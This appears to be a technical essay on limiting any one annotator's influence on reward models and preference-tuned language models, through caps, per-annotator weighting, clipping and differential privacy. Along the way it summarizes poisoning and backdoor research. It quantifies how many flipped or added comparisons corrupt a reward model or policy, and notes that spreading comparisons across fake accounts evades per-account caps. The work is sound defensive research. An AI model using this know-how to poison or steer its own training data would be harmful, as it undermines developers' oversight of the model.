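The same reasoning gives a minimum number of swaps. To make training end at weights the attacker chooses, the swaps must cancel the gradient that the clean data produce at those weights. If the attacker in the running example wants a gap of zero, each choice of A contributes −½ to the gradient there and each choice of B contributes +½, for a total of −63 + 27 = −36. Each swap from A to B adds 1, so the attacker needs 36 swaps, as in the table. Adding a new comparison that favors B contributes only ½, so the tenth annotator in the original example needed 72.

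### Does the count or the share matter?

Adding clean data protects against poisoning only if an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. In that case, a company that doubles its clean data forces the attacker to double the poisoned data too. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, the attacker needs no more than before.

In theory, the attacker's share of the data appears to matter more than the number of comparisons they control. Doubling the clean data in the running example doubles the gradient to be cancelled, so the attacker needs 72 swaps or 144 new comparisons. For attackers who add comparisons to an existing dataset, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that depend on the dataset's size, which Yang and colleagues summarize as linear growth. When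 developers average the loss over N comparisons instead of summing it, K swaps change the gradient by an amount proportional to K/N. This follows from the analysis in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), also by Yang, Xu and Lai.

Several experiments suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training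 data. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, where the researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test preference data or reward models, but Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern with votes in their false-news experiment.

These findings are consistent with each other if an annotator's influence depends on their share of the relevant data. Suppose the developers in the running example add 10,000 comparisons about features that have nothing to do with styles A and B. In a linear model with unrelated features, these comparisons have no effect on the gap. The tenth annotator still needs only 72 comparisons to bring it to zero, even though their share of the whole dataset falls from 29% to 0.7%. Hillel and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way, arguing that most ordinary feedback is unrelated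 to the false claim and so cannot counteract it.

The design of the fine-tuning experiment supports this reading. Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of poisoned harmful requests and clean ones answered with refusals. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which had little bearing on whether the model should refuse. A backdoor is an extreme case, because the attacker supplies all the data containing the trigger phrase.

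Rando and Tramèr draw the opposite conclusion about the policy, suggesting that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the total number. Two passes at a poisoning rate of 3% exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts in total than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This is weak evidence, since the second pass only repeated the same prompts. They did not test the question directly by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed.

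### How much one annotator supplies

Whichever measure is right, some real annotators supply enough data to be a concern. The table uses the figures for the datasets described earlier. It assumes that InstructGPT's 40 contractors shared the work equally and that the early concentration of work in Anthropic's dataset lasted throughout.

| Annotator | Comparisons | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
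| Community Alignment, median | 67 | 0.03% |
| Community Alignment, busiest | up to about 1,000 | under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, one of the 20 or so most prolific | about 6,400 | 4% |
| InstructGPT contractor | 5,000 to 30,000 | 2.5% |

An InstructGPT contractor or a prolific Anthropic worker could supply many times the 212 comparisons that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and could supply the roughly 2,100 that corrupted the policy. Either one's share of the data would also be enough to corrupt the reward model. The Anthropic worker's share would fall just short of the 5% needed to corrupt the policy in the standard attack, but would exceed the 3% that was enough in a single-topic attack.

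The number of votes one chatbot user might cast is harder to estimate, because users decide how often to vote. The 100 to 200 votes in *LLM Hypnosis* would take two or three hours at a minute each, and a user could spread them over several accounts.

The median Community Alignment annotator contributed 67 comparisons, fewer than any of these numbers, but this is less reassuring for subjects that few others have labelled.

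## Capping and clipping each annotator's contribution

The simplest protection is to collect comparisons as usual but train on at most b from each annotator, which privacy researchers call contribution bounding. In the running example, a cap of 20 keeps every comparison from the first nine annotators and removes 160 of the tenth's 180. A is then chosen in 63% of the remaining comparisons, and the gap is +0.53.

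Developers also have to decide which of each annotator's comparisons to keep. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) keeps each person's first contributions. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules for training a small language model. On emails from the energy company Enron, keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than keeping a random selection, but on a dataset of book summaries the choice of rule made almost no difference. With preference data, a random selection is probably safer, because an attacker who knew that only the first or longest comparisons would count could submit the damaging ones first or make them the longest.

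A cap is easy to apply when every comparison belongs to one person, but some belong to two, such as when one person writes the prompt and another judges the responses. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's My Data Too* that keeping as much data as possible while holding everyone to the cap is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. In their experiments, a simple greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most settings.

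### Equal total weight

Developers can also keep all the data and divide each annotator's part of the loss by the number of comparisons they made:

loss = − Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where the inner sum covers annotator j's comparisons. Everyone then has the same total weight. In the running example, nine annotators choose A 70% of the time and one never does, so the average is 63% and the gap is again +0.53. The two methods agree exactly only because the tenth annotator always chooses B. If their choices varied, the result of the cap would depend on which 20 comparisons survived, whereas equal weighting would use all 180.

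Equal weighting, however, gives a lot of influence to people who do very little. Suppose an eleventh annotator makes a single comparison and chooses B. With a cap of 20, the gap falls only from +0.53 to +0.52. With equal weighting it falls to +0.29, because that one choice carries as much weight as all of any other annotator's comparisons together. This also makes it easier to manipulate the result with fake accounts, since each needs only one comparison. A compromise is to give comparisons full weight if their annotator has made at most b, and to multiply their weight by b/nⱼ if the annotator has made more. This uses all the data and keeps the influence of light contributors small.

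Equal weighting changes the result only if prolific annotators judge differently from the rest. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that, for database queries, an average of per-person averages can be completely different from the average of all values, but that the difference did not seem to introduce much bias in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed one of its statistics both ways, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. That comparison covered only 44 cases, too few for anyone to be very prolific.

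### Clipping comparisons or annotators

Caps and weights change the dataset or the loss, while clipping changes the gradients during training. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the usual rule, which replaces a gradient v with

clip(v, C) = v · min{ 1, C/‖v‖ }.

A gradient longer than C keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. Shorter gradients stay as they are.

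Clipping each comparison's gradient to a maximum length C does not limit a prolific annotator's total influence, because the gradients from m comparisons can still add up to a length of mC. In a linear reward model, a comparison's gradient is never longer than its feature difference d, and Cho and Sun note that developers can guarantee a maximum for ‖d‖ by normalizing the features. If they set C to that maximum, clipping has no effect.

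DPO has no built-in limit on the size of a comparison's gradient, because the gradient contains the term ∇π/π, which can become arbitrarily large when the policy gives a response very little probability. Clipping each comparison's gradient stops a single comparison from dominating a training step, but an annotator who contributes thousands of comparisons can still have a large total influence.

A low threshold can even increase the prolific annotator's influence. In the running example, when the model gives A a probability of p, each choice of A raises the gap with a gradient of size 1 − p, and each choice of B lowers it with a gradient of size p. Suppose the developers clip each comparison's gradient at 0.3. With all 360 comparisons, training settles where 126 × 0.3 = 234 × p, which gives p = 0.16 and a gap of −1.65, compared with −0.62 without clipping. Clipping weakened the choices to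 which the model gave the lowest probability, and these were the other annotators' choices of A. Cho and Sun note more generally that clipping biases training when many gradients exceed the threshold.

The alternative is to average before clipping. At each step, the developers draw a batch of annotators, take up to k comparisons from each, and average each annotator's gradients. They clip each average to length C and then average across the batch. Chua and colleagues use this procedure with added noise, as does *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026). In a batch of n annotators, no annotator can contribute more than C/n to the update, however many comparisons they made.

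In the running example, the average gradient of someone who chooses A with frequency q is p − q. If the developers average the gradients from all of each annotator's comparisons and clip each average at 0.2, the size of the tenth annotator's gradient drops from p to 0.2. Training settles where 9 × (0.7 − p) = 0.2, so p = 0.68 and the gap is +0.74.

| Method | Share preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
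| No limit | 35% | −0.62 |
| Clip each comparison at 0.3 | 16% | −1.65 |
| Cap of 20 comparisons | 63% | +0.53 |
| Equal total weight | 63% | +0.53 |
| Clip each annotator's average at 0.2 | 68% | +0.74 |
| Tenth annotator absent | 70% | +0.85 |

The last method comes closest to ignoring the tenth annotator, but it would treat an honest person who always preferred B the same way. It also works only if each average covers enough comparisons. If the developers drew one comparison per annotator at each step, almost everyone's gradient would exceed 0.2 at times, and clipping would exaggerate the majority's preference to a gap of about +2.0.

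Experiments on language models also favour averaging before clipping. Chua and colleagues found that it made results less sensitive to the clipping threshold than clipping each record did, and that it usually gave slightly better models when noise was added for privacy. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, found that it generally did better than per-record clipping when each person's examples were diverse. Both teams combined per-record clipping with a cap of k records per person, which limits each person's total contribution to kC.

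### From a limited pull to a limited shift

For a linear reward model, the force-over-curvature lemma turns these limits into a guarantee about the trained weights. Suppose the developers average the loss over N comparisons and add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². Let G be the largest possible feature difference ‖d‖. Each comparison adds a gradient of length at most G/N to the average, so an annotator with m comparisons has a force of at most mG/N. Removing their terms therefore moves the weights by at most

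mG / (λN).

If the developers also recompute the average over the remaining N − m comparisons, each of those comparisons gains a little weight and the bound doubles.

The bound depends on m/N, the annotator's share of the data. With λ = 0.1 and G = 2, a worker who supplied 4% of the comparisons, as Anthropic's most prolific workers did, could move the weights by at most 0.8. Community Alignment's busiest annotator, who supplied less than 0.5%, could move them by at most 0.1. Equal weighting replaces m/N with 1 divided by the number of annotators, which lowers the bound to about 0.006 for Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators. In the running example, a cap of 20 gives m = 20, N = 200 and G = 1, so the bound is 1 when λ = 0.1.

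No comparable bound follows when developers train a large neural network. The linear model's bound depends on how training changes s, the distance between the weights in two runs, one with the annotator and one without. If the annotator changes the average gradient by at most c and the step size is η, the annotator adds at most ηc to s at each step. In the linear model with a penalty, each step also multiplies the existing distance by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks it as long as η is small enough. The two effects balance at s = c/λ, so the distance never exceeds that value, however long training lasts.

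A neural network's loss is not convex, so the distance between the two runs may not shrink. The annotator's clipped contributions can add up over thousands of steps. Because the runs now have different weights, the other annotators' gradients also differ between them, which can drive the runs further apart. If each step widened the distance by 0.1%, an early difference would grow twentyfold in 3,000 steps. Clipping limits an annotator's effect on each update, but it puts no useful limit on their effect on the finished reward model's scores. Adding noise at every step restores a guarantee for the whole of training, but that guarantee is about probabilities instead of distances.

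### Choosing the cap

A low cap can discard most of the data. Senders in the Enron dataset wrote 13.2 emails each on average, but the median was 2 and the maximum was 5,049. A cap of 2 emails per sender would keep at most 15% of the emails. Contributions to Community Alignment are much more even, and a cap at the median of 67 comparisons per annotator would keep more than half of the comparisons.

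Capping contributions discards useful data. Chua and colleagues measured the effect on the Enron emails using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they clipped each email's gradient and added no noise, raising the cap from 2 to 10 improved perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5. With enough noise for a strong privacy guarantee (ε = 1), a cap of 5 gave the best perplexity, 34.3, because the noise has to grow with the cap.

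Amin and colleagues worked out this trade-off for the simplest case, adding up one number from each person. If x_i is person i's number, T is the cap and the published total includes Laplace noise of scale T/ε, the expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, x_i − T).

The first term is variance from the noise, and the second is bias from what the cap removes. Raising T by 1 adds 1/ε to the first term and subtracts 1 from the second for each person above the cap. Raising the cap therefore reduces their sum as long as more than 1/ε people exceed it, and the best cap is the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution. Suppose the developers in the running example want to publish the total number of comparisons with ε = 0.5. The best cap is the second largest contribution, 20, and the error is at most 40 + 160 = 200. With a cap of 180, the error bound would be 360.

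Practitioners had often set the cap at the median instead. Amin and colleagues compared the median, the 95th percentile and their own rule by counting the ratings in MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 people. The first two each did well at some values of ε and badly at others, while their rule was almost always better.

They prove a bound for model training that has three parts: bias from the cap, ordinary sampling error and privacy noise. The bias disappears if everyone's data are alike, but they note that very active users often behave differently from occasional ones. In general, the bias is at most 2√(1 − r), where r is the fraction of the data that the cap keeps. Since losses in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, this limit is informative only if the cap keeps more than three quarters of the data. In simulations with a few very active users, the best cap affected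 only two to eight people.

Collecting more data does not remove the trade-off if the busiest annotators keep supplying the same share of it. A cap that grows with the dataset does not reduce their influence, or therefore the noise, while a fixed cap discards more of their data as the dataset grows. Amin and colleagues suspected that some trade-off of this kind was unavoidable. Northeastern University's *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* proves the related result that, when estimating averages, no method can achieve low bias, low variance and strong privacy for every distribution.

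*Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) refined the rule for counts in d categories. It showed that capping at the ⌈d/ε⌉-th largest contribution gives at most twice the error of the best possible cap. More categories need more noise, so the cap should be lower. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) objects that Amin and colleagues' analysis omits the error from estimating the cap privately. In its simulations of estimating an average, Amin and colleagues' method did slightly worse than adding noise without a cap.

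Their own method keeps every value but squeezes a prolific person's values towards the middle of the range. In the running example, with ε = 1 and A counted as 1 and B as 0, it would turn each of the tenth annotator's zeros into 0.44. A's share would then be 57% and the gap +0.29. More comparisons from the tenth annotator could bring the gap closer to zero but never make it negative.

The median can be a reasonable cap for language models. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that it worked well when training sampled individual examples at random. When training sampled whole users, they got better results by predicting the noise for each possible cap and choosing the cap that minimized it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) also suggests the median as a starting point for tuning.

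These results apply only partly to developers who want to limit one annotator's influence. Without privacy noise, Amin and colleagues' rule sets the cap at the largest contribution, so nothing is capped. They also count any departure from the full-data result as error. In the running example, the gap is −0.62 with the full data and +0.53 with the cap. By their measure the capped result is badly biased, although the developers may have introduced the cap to get that result.

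### When the most prolific annotators are the most expert

Developers often give more work to people they trust. Anthropic, for instance, vetted its most prolific workers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another project that relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. A cap would remove some of the best data in projects like these.

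A cap might also achieve less than expected. Suppose Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers each made 6,400 of the 160,000 comparisons, and nobody else made more than 1,000. A cap of 1,000 would discard about two thirds of the data, leaving 52,000 comparisons, but would only reduce each of those 20 workers' shares from 4% to 1.9%.

None of the methods above can distinguish expertise from manipulation. Suppose the tenth annotator is a pharmacist who has noticed that style A tends to get drug doses wrong, while the other nine find it pleasant to read. The uncapped gap of −0.62 is then the better answer, and a cap of 20 restores the mistaken preference for style A. Developers could give experts a higher limit, which *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) allows in its algorithm. The bound on how far each expert can move the weights then rises in proportion, and so does the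 damage if one of them is dishonest or loses control of their account.

Hiring more experts avoids this problem but costs more. Nine pharmacists with 20 comparisons each would produce the same gap of −0.62, and removing any one of them would change it by only 0.09.

All of these limits also depend on knowing which comparisons came from the same person. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, point out that developers must therefore store stable identifiers that they might otherwise delete to protect people's privacy. Identifiers such as browser cookies also don't correspond one-to-one with people. If the tenth annotator splits 180 comparisons evenly across nine accounts, a cap of 20 per account removes none of them and the gap returns to −0.62.

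## Differential privacy for everything an annotator contributed

Clipping alone guarantees little about a trained neural network. Adding enough random noise can provide annotator-level differential privacy, which means that any result is about equally likely no matter how one annotator answered.

In the running example, suppose the developers calculate how often each of the ten annotators chose A and publish the average of the ten rates. Each rate lies between 0 and 1, so changing one annotator's answers can move the average by at most 1/10. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/(10ε) to the average therefore provides annotator-level differential privacy, however many comparisons each person made. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. The true average is 63%, so the published figure falls below 50%, ranking style B above style A, about 14% of the time.

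With a thousand annotators, the standard deviation is only 0.0014. More comparisons from the same ten people would not reduce the noise, since each person's rate could still change from 0 to 1. Only annotators who judged the feature in question count, so if just ten of a thousand labelled responses in Welsh, the noise for a feature of those responses is as large as it would be in a project with ten annotators.

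### What each guarantee protects

Most research on private preference training protects single labels, each of which records which of two responses an annotator chose. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) limits what a reward model reveals about one label and assumes that the prompt and responses are already public. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) also protect single labels. Cho and Sun protect the whole comparison because users may mention their health or other private matters in the prompt.

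None of these guarantees protects a frequent contributor much. Cho and Sun's strictest setting was ε = 0.5 for each of 32,000 comparisons. A worker who supplied 4% of them would have a total ε of 640.

Zhang, Lei et al. protect all of an annotator's labels together, but not the prompts. Chua et al. and Charles et al. protect everything a person contributed, but they train language models on people's text rather than reward models on their preferences.

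### Randomized response

Randomized response began in 1965 as a way to ask embarrassing survey questions. Each answer stays as it is with probability

κ = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

and otherwise becomes its opposite. At ε = 1, κ is 73%. A recorded "A" is then e^ε times as likely if the annotator chose A as if they chose B, which is exactly what ε-differential privacy for one label allows.

Training on the altered answers as if they were real would weaken every preference. The first nine annotators in the running example chose A 70% of the time. After randomization at ε = 1, about 59% of the recorded answers are for A, and the fitted gap is +0.37 instead of +0.85. But the developers know κ, so they can undo the effect on average. They subtract 1 − κ from the recorded share and multiply the result by

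c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1. This brings the expected share back to 70%.

A reward model with many weights needs a similar correction to its loss. Chowdhury and colleagues first considered the obvious approach of choosing the rewards that make the randomized answers most probable. They could bound its error only when ε is larger than the largest possible reward gap, because at smaller values the loss may not be convex. They therefore designed a different loss. If ℓ(y) is the usual loss for answer y, the corrected loss for a recorded answer z is

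κ · ℓ(z) − (1 − κ) · ℓ(opposite of z).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, is 2κ − 1 times the usual loss on the true answer, because the terms for the wrong answer cancel. Training on the corrected loss therefore estimates the same rewards as training on the true answers, but with more random error.

Wu and colleagues express the cost as a smaller effective sample: n randomized comparisons are worth about n/c(ε)² ordinary ones.

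| ε for each answer | Answers left unchanged | What 1,000 comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 214 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 819 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 999 |

The advantage of randomized response over the other methods in this section is that answers can be randomized before they reach the developers, so annotators don't have to trust the developers. Researchers call this the local model of privacy. In the central model, developers hold the true answers and add noise later. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the local model loses much more accuracy. For n comparisons, the extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the local model and 1/n in the central one.

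### When an annotator gives many answers

To protect an annotator who gives m answers with a total budget of ε, randomized response has to use ε/m for each. The correction factor c(ε/m) is then roughly 2m/ε, so it grows in proportion to m. Having more answers reduces the random error, but only by a factor of √m. With n annotators, the error is therefore proportional to

(2m/ε) × 1/√(nm) = (2/ε) × √(m/n),

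which grows with √m. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for linear reward models. Collecting more answers from each person makes the reward model less accurate.

Suppose all ten annotators in the running example give 20 answers each, with a total ε of 1 per person. Each answer gets a budget of 0.05, and the correction multiplies every error by 40. The estimate of A's share has a standard deviation of 1.41, or 141 percentage points, so it is useless. If each person gave only one answer, the standard deviation would be 0.34. Averaging the ten rates and adding noise once, as at the start of this section, gives a standard deviation of 0.14.

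Large datasets have the same problem. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons, about 65 per annotator. If each annotator had made 65, randomized response with ε = 1 per person would leave the whole dataset about as informative as 14 comparisons without added noise.

### Adding noise during training

The usual alternative is to leave the answers alone and add noise to the gradients. Charles and colleagues describe a version that protects whole people. Applied to annotators, each training step works as follows:

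1. Include each annotator in the batch with a fixed probability.
2. Average the gradients of up to k comparisons from each annotator and clip the average to length C, as before.
3. Add up the clipped averages, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation νC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected number of annotators in the batch and update the weights.

One annotator can change the sum in step 3 by at most C, and the noise is on the same scale, so the result reveals only a little about whether that annotator took part. The total information revealed grows with the number of training steps, but leaving most annotators out of each batch reduces it. Software calculates the noise multiplier ν that a given ε and δ require.

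Noise is a bigger problem for models with many weights, because it affects every one of them. If the model has d weights, the noise added to the sum has a typical length of νC√d. With 2,500 weights and ν = 1, this is 50C. Even if 50 annotators agreed completely, their combined gradient would only be as long as the noise. Noise from different steps partly cancels out, but its growth with d is still a good reason to train only the last layer of a reward model, as Zhang et al. and Cho and Sun both did.

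### Sampling people or comparisons

Developers can also sample individual comparisons, clip each one's gradient and add more noise to make up for annotators who appear several times. The extra noise needed is hard to calculate. General-purpose formulas gave an ε that grew exponentially with the number of examples per person. Charles and colleagues calculated the exact amount for this kind of training and found that ε grew nearly linearly. In the worst case, all of a person's gradients point in the same direction, so the privacy loss depends on how many of that person's examples land in the same batch, which is usually few.

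Sampling people generally works better when each person's examples are varied. If someone's k gradients point in unrelated directions, their average is about √k times shorter than a single gradient, so the developers can use a lower clipping threshold and add less noise. Annotators who judge many subjects are closer to this case. Averaging does not shorten gradients that all point the same way, and those of someone who always votes for the same style are closer to that, so clipping averages at a low threshold reduces that person's influence most.

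Charles and colleagues tested both methods by fine-tuning a language model with 350 million parameters. One dataset had 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other had 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, with each website counted as a user. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning. On Stack Overflow, sampling people did at least as well as the other method in every setting. On the news articles, it did better in many settings, especially with a large computing budget. The paper lists strict privacy among the conditions that favour sampling people, but in a separate account, team members Ganesh and Charles name it as an exception for the news articles.

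The reported values of ε warrant some caution. For the news articles, the researchers calculated privacy as though there were ten times as many websites. They also shuffled the data, although their formulas assume independent random draws. Shuffling can give weaker privacy than independent draws, and they say that nobody should use this shortcut to report guarantees for sensitive data.

For a fixed amount of computation on Stack Overflow, including more people in each batch, up to 512, worked better than taking more than one example from anyone. The same approach could work badly for reward models because, as the running example showed, clipping at a low threshold exaggerates the majority's preference when each annotator contributes only one comparison per step. A threshold above the largest possible gradient avoids that distortion but requires more noise.

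### Using agreement to reduce the noise

In ordinary noisy training, the noise depends on the clipping threshold, even if all the annotators agree. AUP-RLHF, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds less noise when they do. If annotators share the same preferences, the averages of their m gradients differ from each other by only about 1/√m. Each step of AUP-RLHF uses a distance τ of roughly this size:

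1. Draw a batch of annotators and average each one's gradients.
2. Count the pairs of averages that lie within τ of each other, and add noise to the count. If fewer than about four fifths of the pairs do, stop training.
3. Drop any annotator whose average lies within 2τ of less than half of the batch, and keep anyone within 2τ of at least two thirds. In between, keep the annotator with a probability that rises from 0 to 1.
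4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and update the weights.

In the running example, the first nine annotators have identical averages and the tenth's differs from theirs by 0.7. With τ = 0.2, the method drops the tenth annotator and, apart from the noise, the gap returns to +0.85. But the check in step 2 barely succeeds, because 82 of the 100 pairs agree, counting each annotator's match with themselves. With so few annotators and ε = 1, the noise in the count would make each check fail about half the time, so training would soon stop.

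Larger batches make the check more reliable, but they don't help if annotators actually disagree. Suppose a fraction x of annotators consistently prefer B and the rest prefer A. The share of pairs of annotators who agree is x² + (1 − x)², which falls below four fifths once x exceeds about 11%. AUP-RLHF therefore ignores a small group with different tastes and stops training if the group is larger. Its theory assumes that everyone's answers come from a single reward function, an assumption that doesn't suit projects that ask annotators for their own opinions.

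Zhang and colleagues compare the methods for a linear reward model with d weights and n annotators who each make m comparisons. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Error due to privacy |
|---|---|
| Randomized response, upper bound | d√m / (√n ε) |
| AUP-RLHF, upper bound | d√d / (√m n ε) |
| Any annotator-level private method, lower bound | √d / (√m n ε) |

Every method also has an ordinary sampling error of at least d/√(nm). AUP-RLHF's error bound is smaller than randomized response's by a factor of m√n/√d, which is about 67 for 1,800 annotators, 50 comparisons each and 1,000 weights. Its error falls as annotators contribute more comparisons. The bound is still d times larger than the lower bound, so a much better method may exist. The bound also assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out training the whole neural network.

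### How well AUP-RLHF worked

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. One task was to write positive film reviews, using 2,500 annotators with 10 comparisons each. The other was to summarize Reddit posts, using 1,800 annotators with 50 comparisons each. They compared AUP-RLHF with randomized response and with two methods from Chua and colleagues, one that samples people and one that samples individual records.

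AUP-RLHF did best of the four on both tasks. For the film reviews, it earned higher rewards than the others for the same amount of drift from the original model. For the summaries, GPT-4 judged each policy's output against that of the model before RLHF. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of these comparisons, so private RLHF had made the summaries worse. AUP-RLHF's win rate with Gemma rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8.

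The researchers also report the noise that the summarization task required. The table compares AUP-RLHF with noisy training that clips each annotator's average.

| ε | AUP-RLHF, 5 comparisons each | Clipping, 5 comparisons each | AUP-RLHF, 50 comparisons each | Clipping, 50 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

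AUP-RLHF needed much less noise in most cases, but its advantage disappeared at ε = 1 with 50 comparisons per annotator. Noise rises with that number here because the total amount of data is fixed, so each batch contains fewer people.

In both tasks, every annotator made the same number of comparisons. With real data, developers would first have to cap the number of comparisons they use from prolific annotators, and the experiments do not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

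### Making only the reward model private

Another way to preserve accuracy is to add noise at only one stage of RLHF. Anything computed from a private reward model, without returning to the annotators' data, has the same privacy guarantee. Cho and Sun therefore add noise only while training the reward model. To answer a prompt, their system generates several responses with the original language model and picks the one that the private reward model scores highest.

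They compared this with two methods that add noise to the policy's training. One was a private version of DPO. The other trained a private reward model on half of the data and a private policy on the other half. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for drifting from the original policy, their method fell short of the best possible policy by 0.024, compared with 0.059 for the split-data method and 0.270 for private DPO. With a weaker penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO did better, falling short by 0.176 compared with 0.323 for their method, because a policy that relies heavily on the rewards magnifies errors in them.

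Cho and Sun also trained on Anthropic's comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their reward model picked the response that people preferred in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. The other two methods scored 52% to 53%, but those figures are not quite comparable because they measure how often the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability, which isn't what policies are mainly for. The reward model's accuracy barely improved with a larger ε, so the frozen language model probably limited it more than the noise did. Rando and Tramèr's reward models, which were larger and had no privacy protection, reached about 74% on similar data.

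These results apply to protecting one comparison at a time. The same design works for whole annotators if the developers clip each annotator's average gradient, but the noise would then have to hide much more than one comparison. If annotators wrote the prompts and the developers reuse them to train the policy, the reward model's guarantee doesn't cover the resulting policy, because that training uses the annotators' data again.

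### Can privacy stop an annotator from steering the model?

The limit that differential privacy puts on lying also applies to steering. Suppose that some bad outcome, such as a reward model that favours insecure code, has probability p if the annotator answers honestly. With δ = 0, lying can raise that probability to at most the smaller of

e^ε · p and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p).

| Chance if honest | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 3 | Limit at ε = 8 |
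|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 82% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee is meaningful for outcomes that were already unlikely. At ε = 8, where AUP-RLHF first produced better summaries than the original model, the guarantee would allow one annotator to raise an outcome's probability from 1% to nearly 100%.

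These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) tested attacks on two simpler kinds of private training, one that adds noise to the objective and one that adds it to the final weights. Both resisted an attacker who controlled only a few training examples, but the protection weakened as the attacker controlled more. The attacks did less damage than the theory permits, although a better attack might reach the limit. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cho and Sun tested attacks on their private reward models.

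Much of the practical protection may come from clipping or averaging rather than from the noise. In the running example, suppose the developers publish the noisy average of ten rates, and the tenth annotator replaces someone who chose A 70% of the time. This lowers the average from 70% to 63%. At ε = 1, the chance that B ends up ahead doubles from 7% to 14%. At ε = 8, it rises from about 1 in 18 million to 1 in 66,000. That is a 270-fold increase, but the annotator is still very unlikely to succeed because averaging limits them to a tenth of the vote.

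At ε = 1, the noise does as much harm as the attacker. It puts B ahead 7% of the time when everyone prefers A, which a plain average would never do. A developer who worried only about steering, and could use a simple average or a linear model with a penalty, would do better without noise. The case for noise is stronger for a neural network, but only if ε is small.

The honest pharmacist from the previous section has the same effect on the average as someone who chooses B out of malice, so noise large enough to conceal one also conceals the other. Noise is less likely to hide a view that many people share. With a thousand annotators and ε = 1, one person can move the average by at most 0.001, which is less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.0014, but fifty people who agree, or fifty fake accounts, can move it by 0.05.

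### Tampering after the noise

Randomized response has another weakness as a defence, because the correction for random flips also magnifies any false answers inserted after randomization. Suppose an attacker changes 18 of the first nine annotators' 180 answers from A to B. If the attacker does this before randomization at ε = 1, the corrected share for A is 60% on average and the gap is +0.41, the same as without privacy. If the attacker does it afterwards, the recorded share falls from 59% to 49%, and the correction multiplies this drop by 2.16, giving a corrected share of 48% and a gap of −0.07.

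Zhou and colleagues prove bounds with the same difference for linear reward models and a simplified form of DPO. The attacker can inspect the data and change any fraction α of the labels. When the comparisons cover all the features well, the error due to the attack is at most proportional to α if the attack comes before randomization, and to c(ε) · α if it comes after. Collecting more data does not reduce this error. They think the extra factor c(ε) is unavoidable when coverage is good but may be smaller when it is poor. Tampering after randomization also did more harm in their experiments with the language model GPT2-large.

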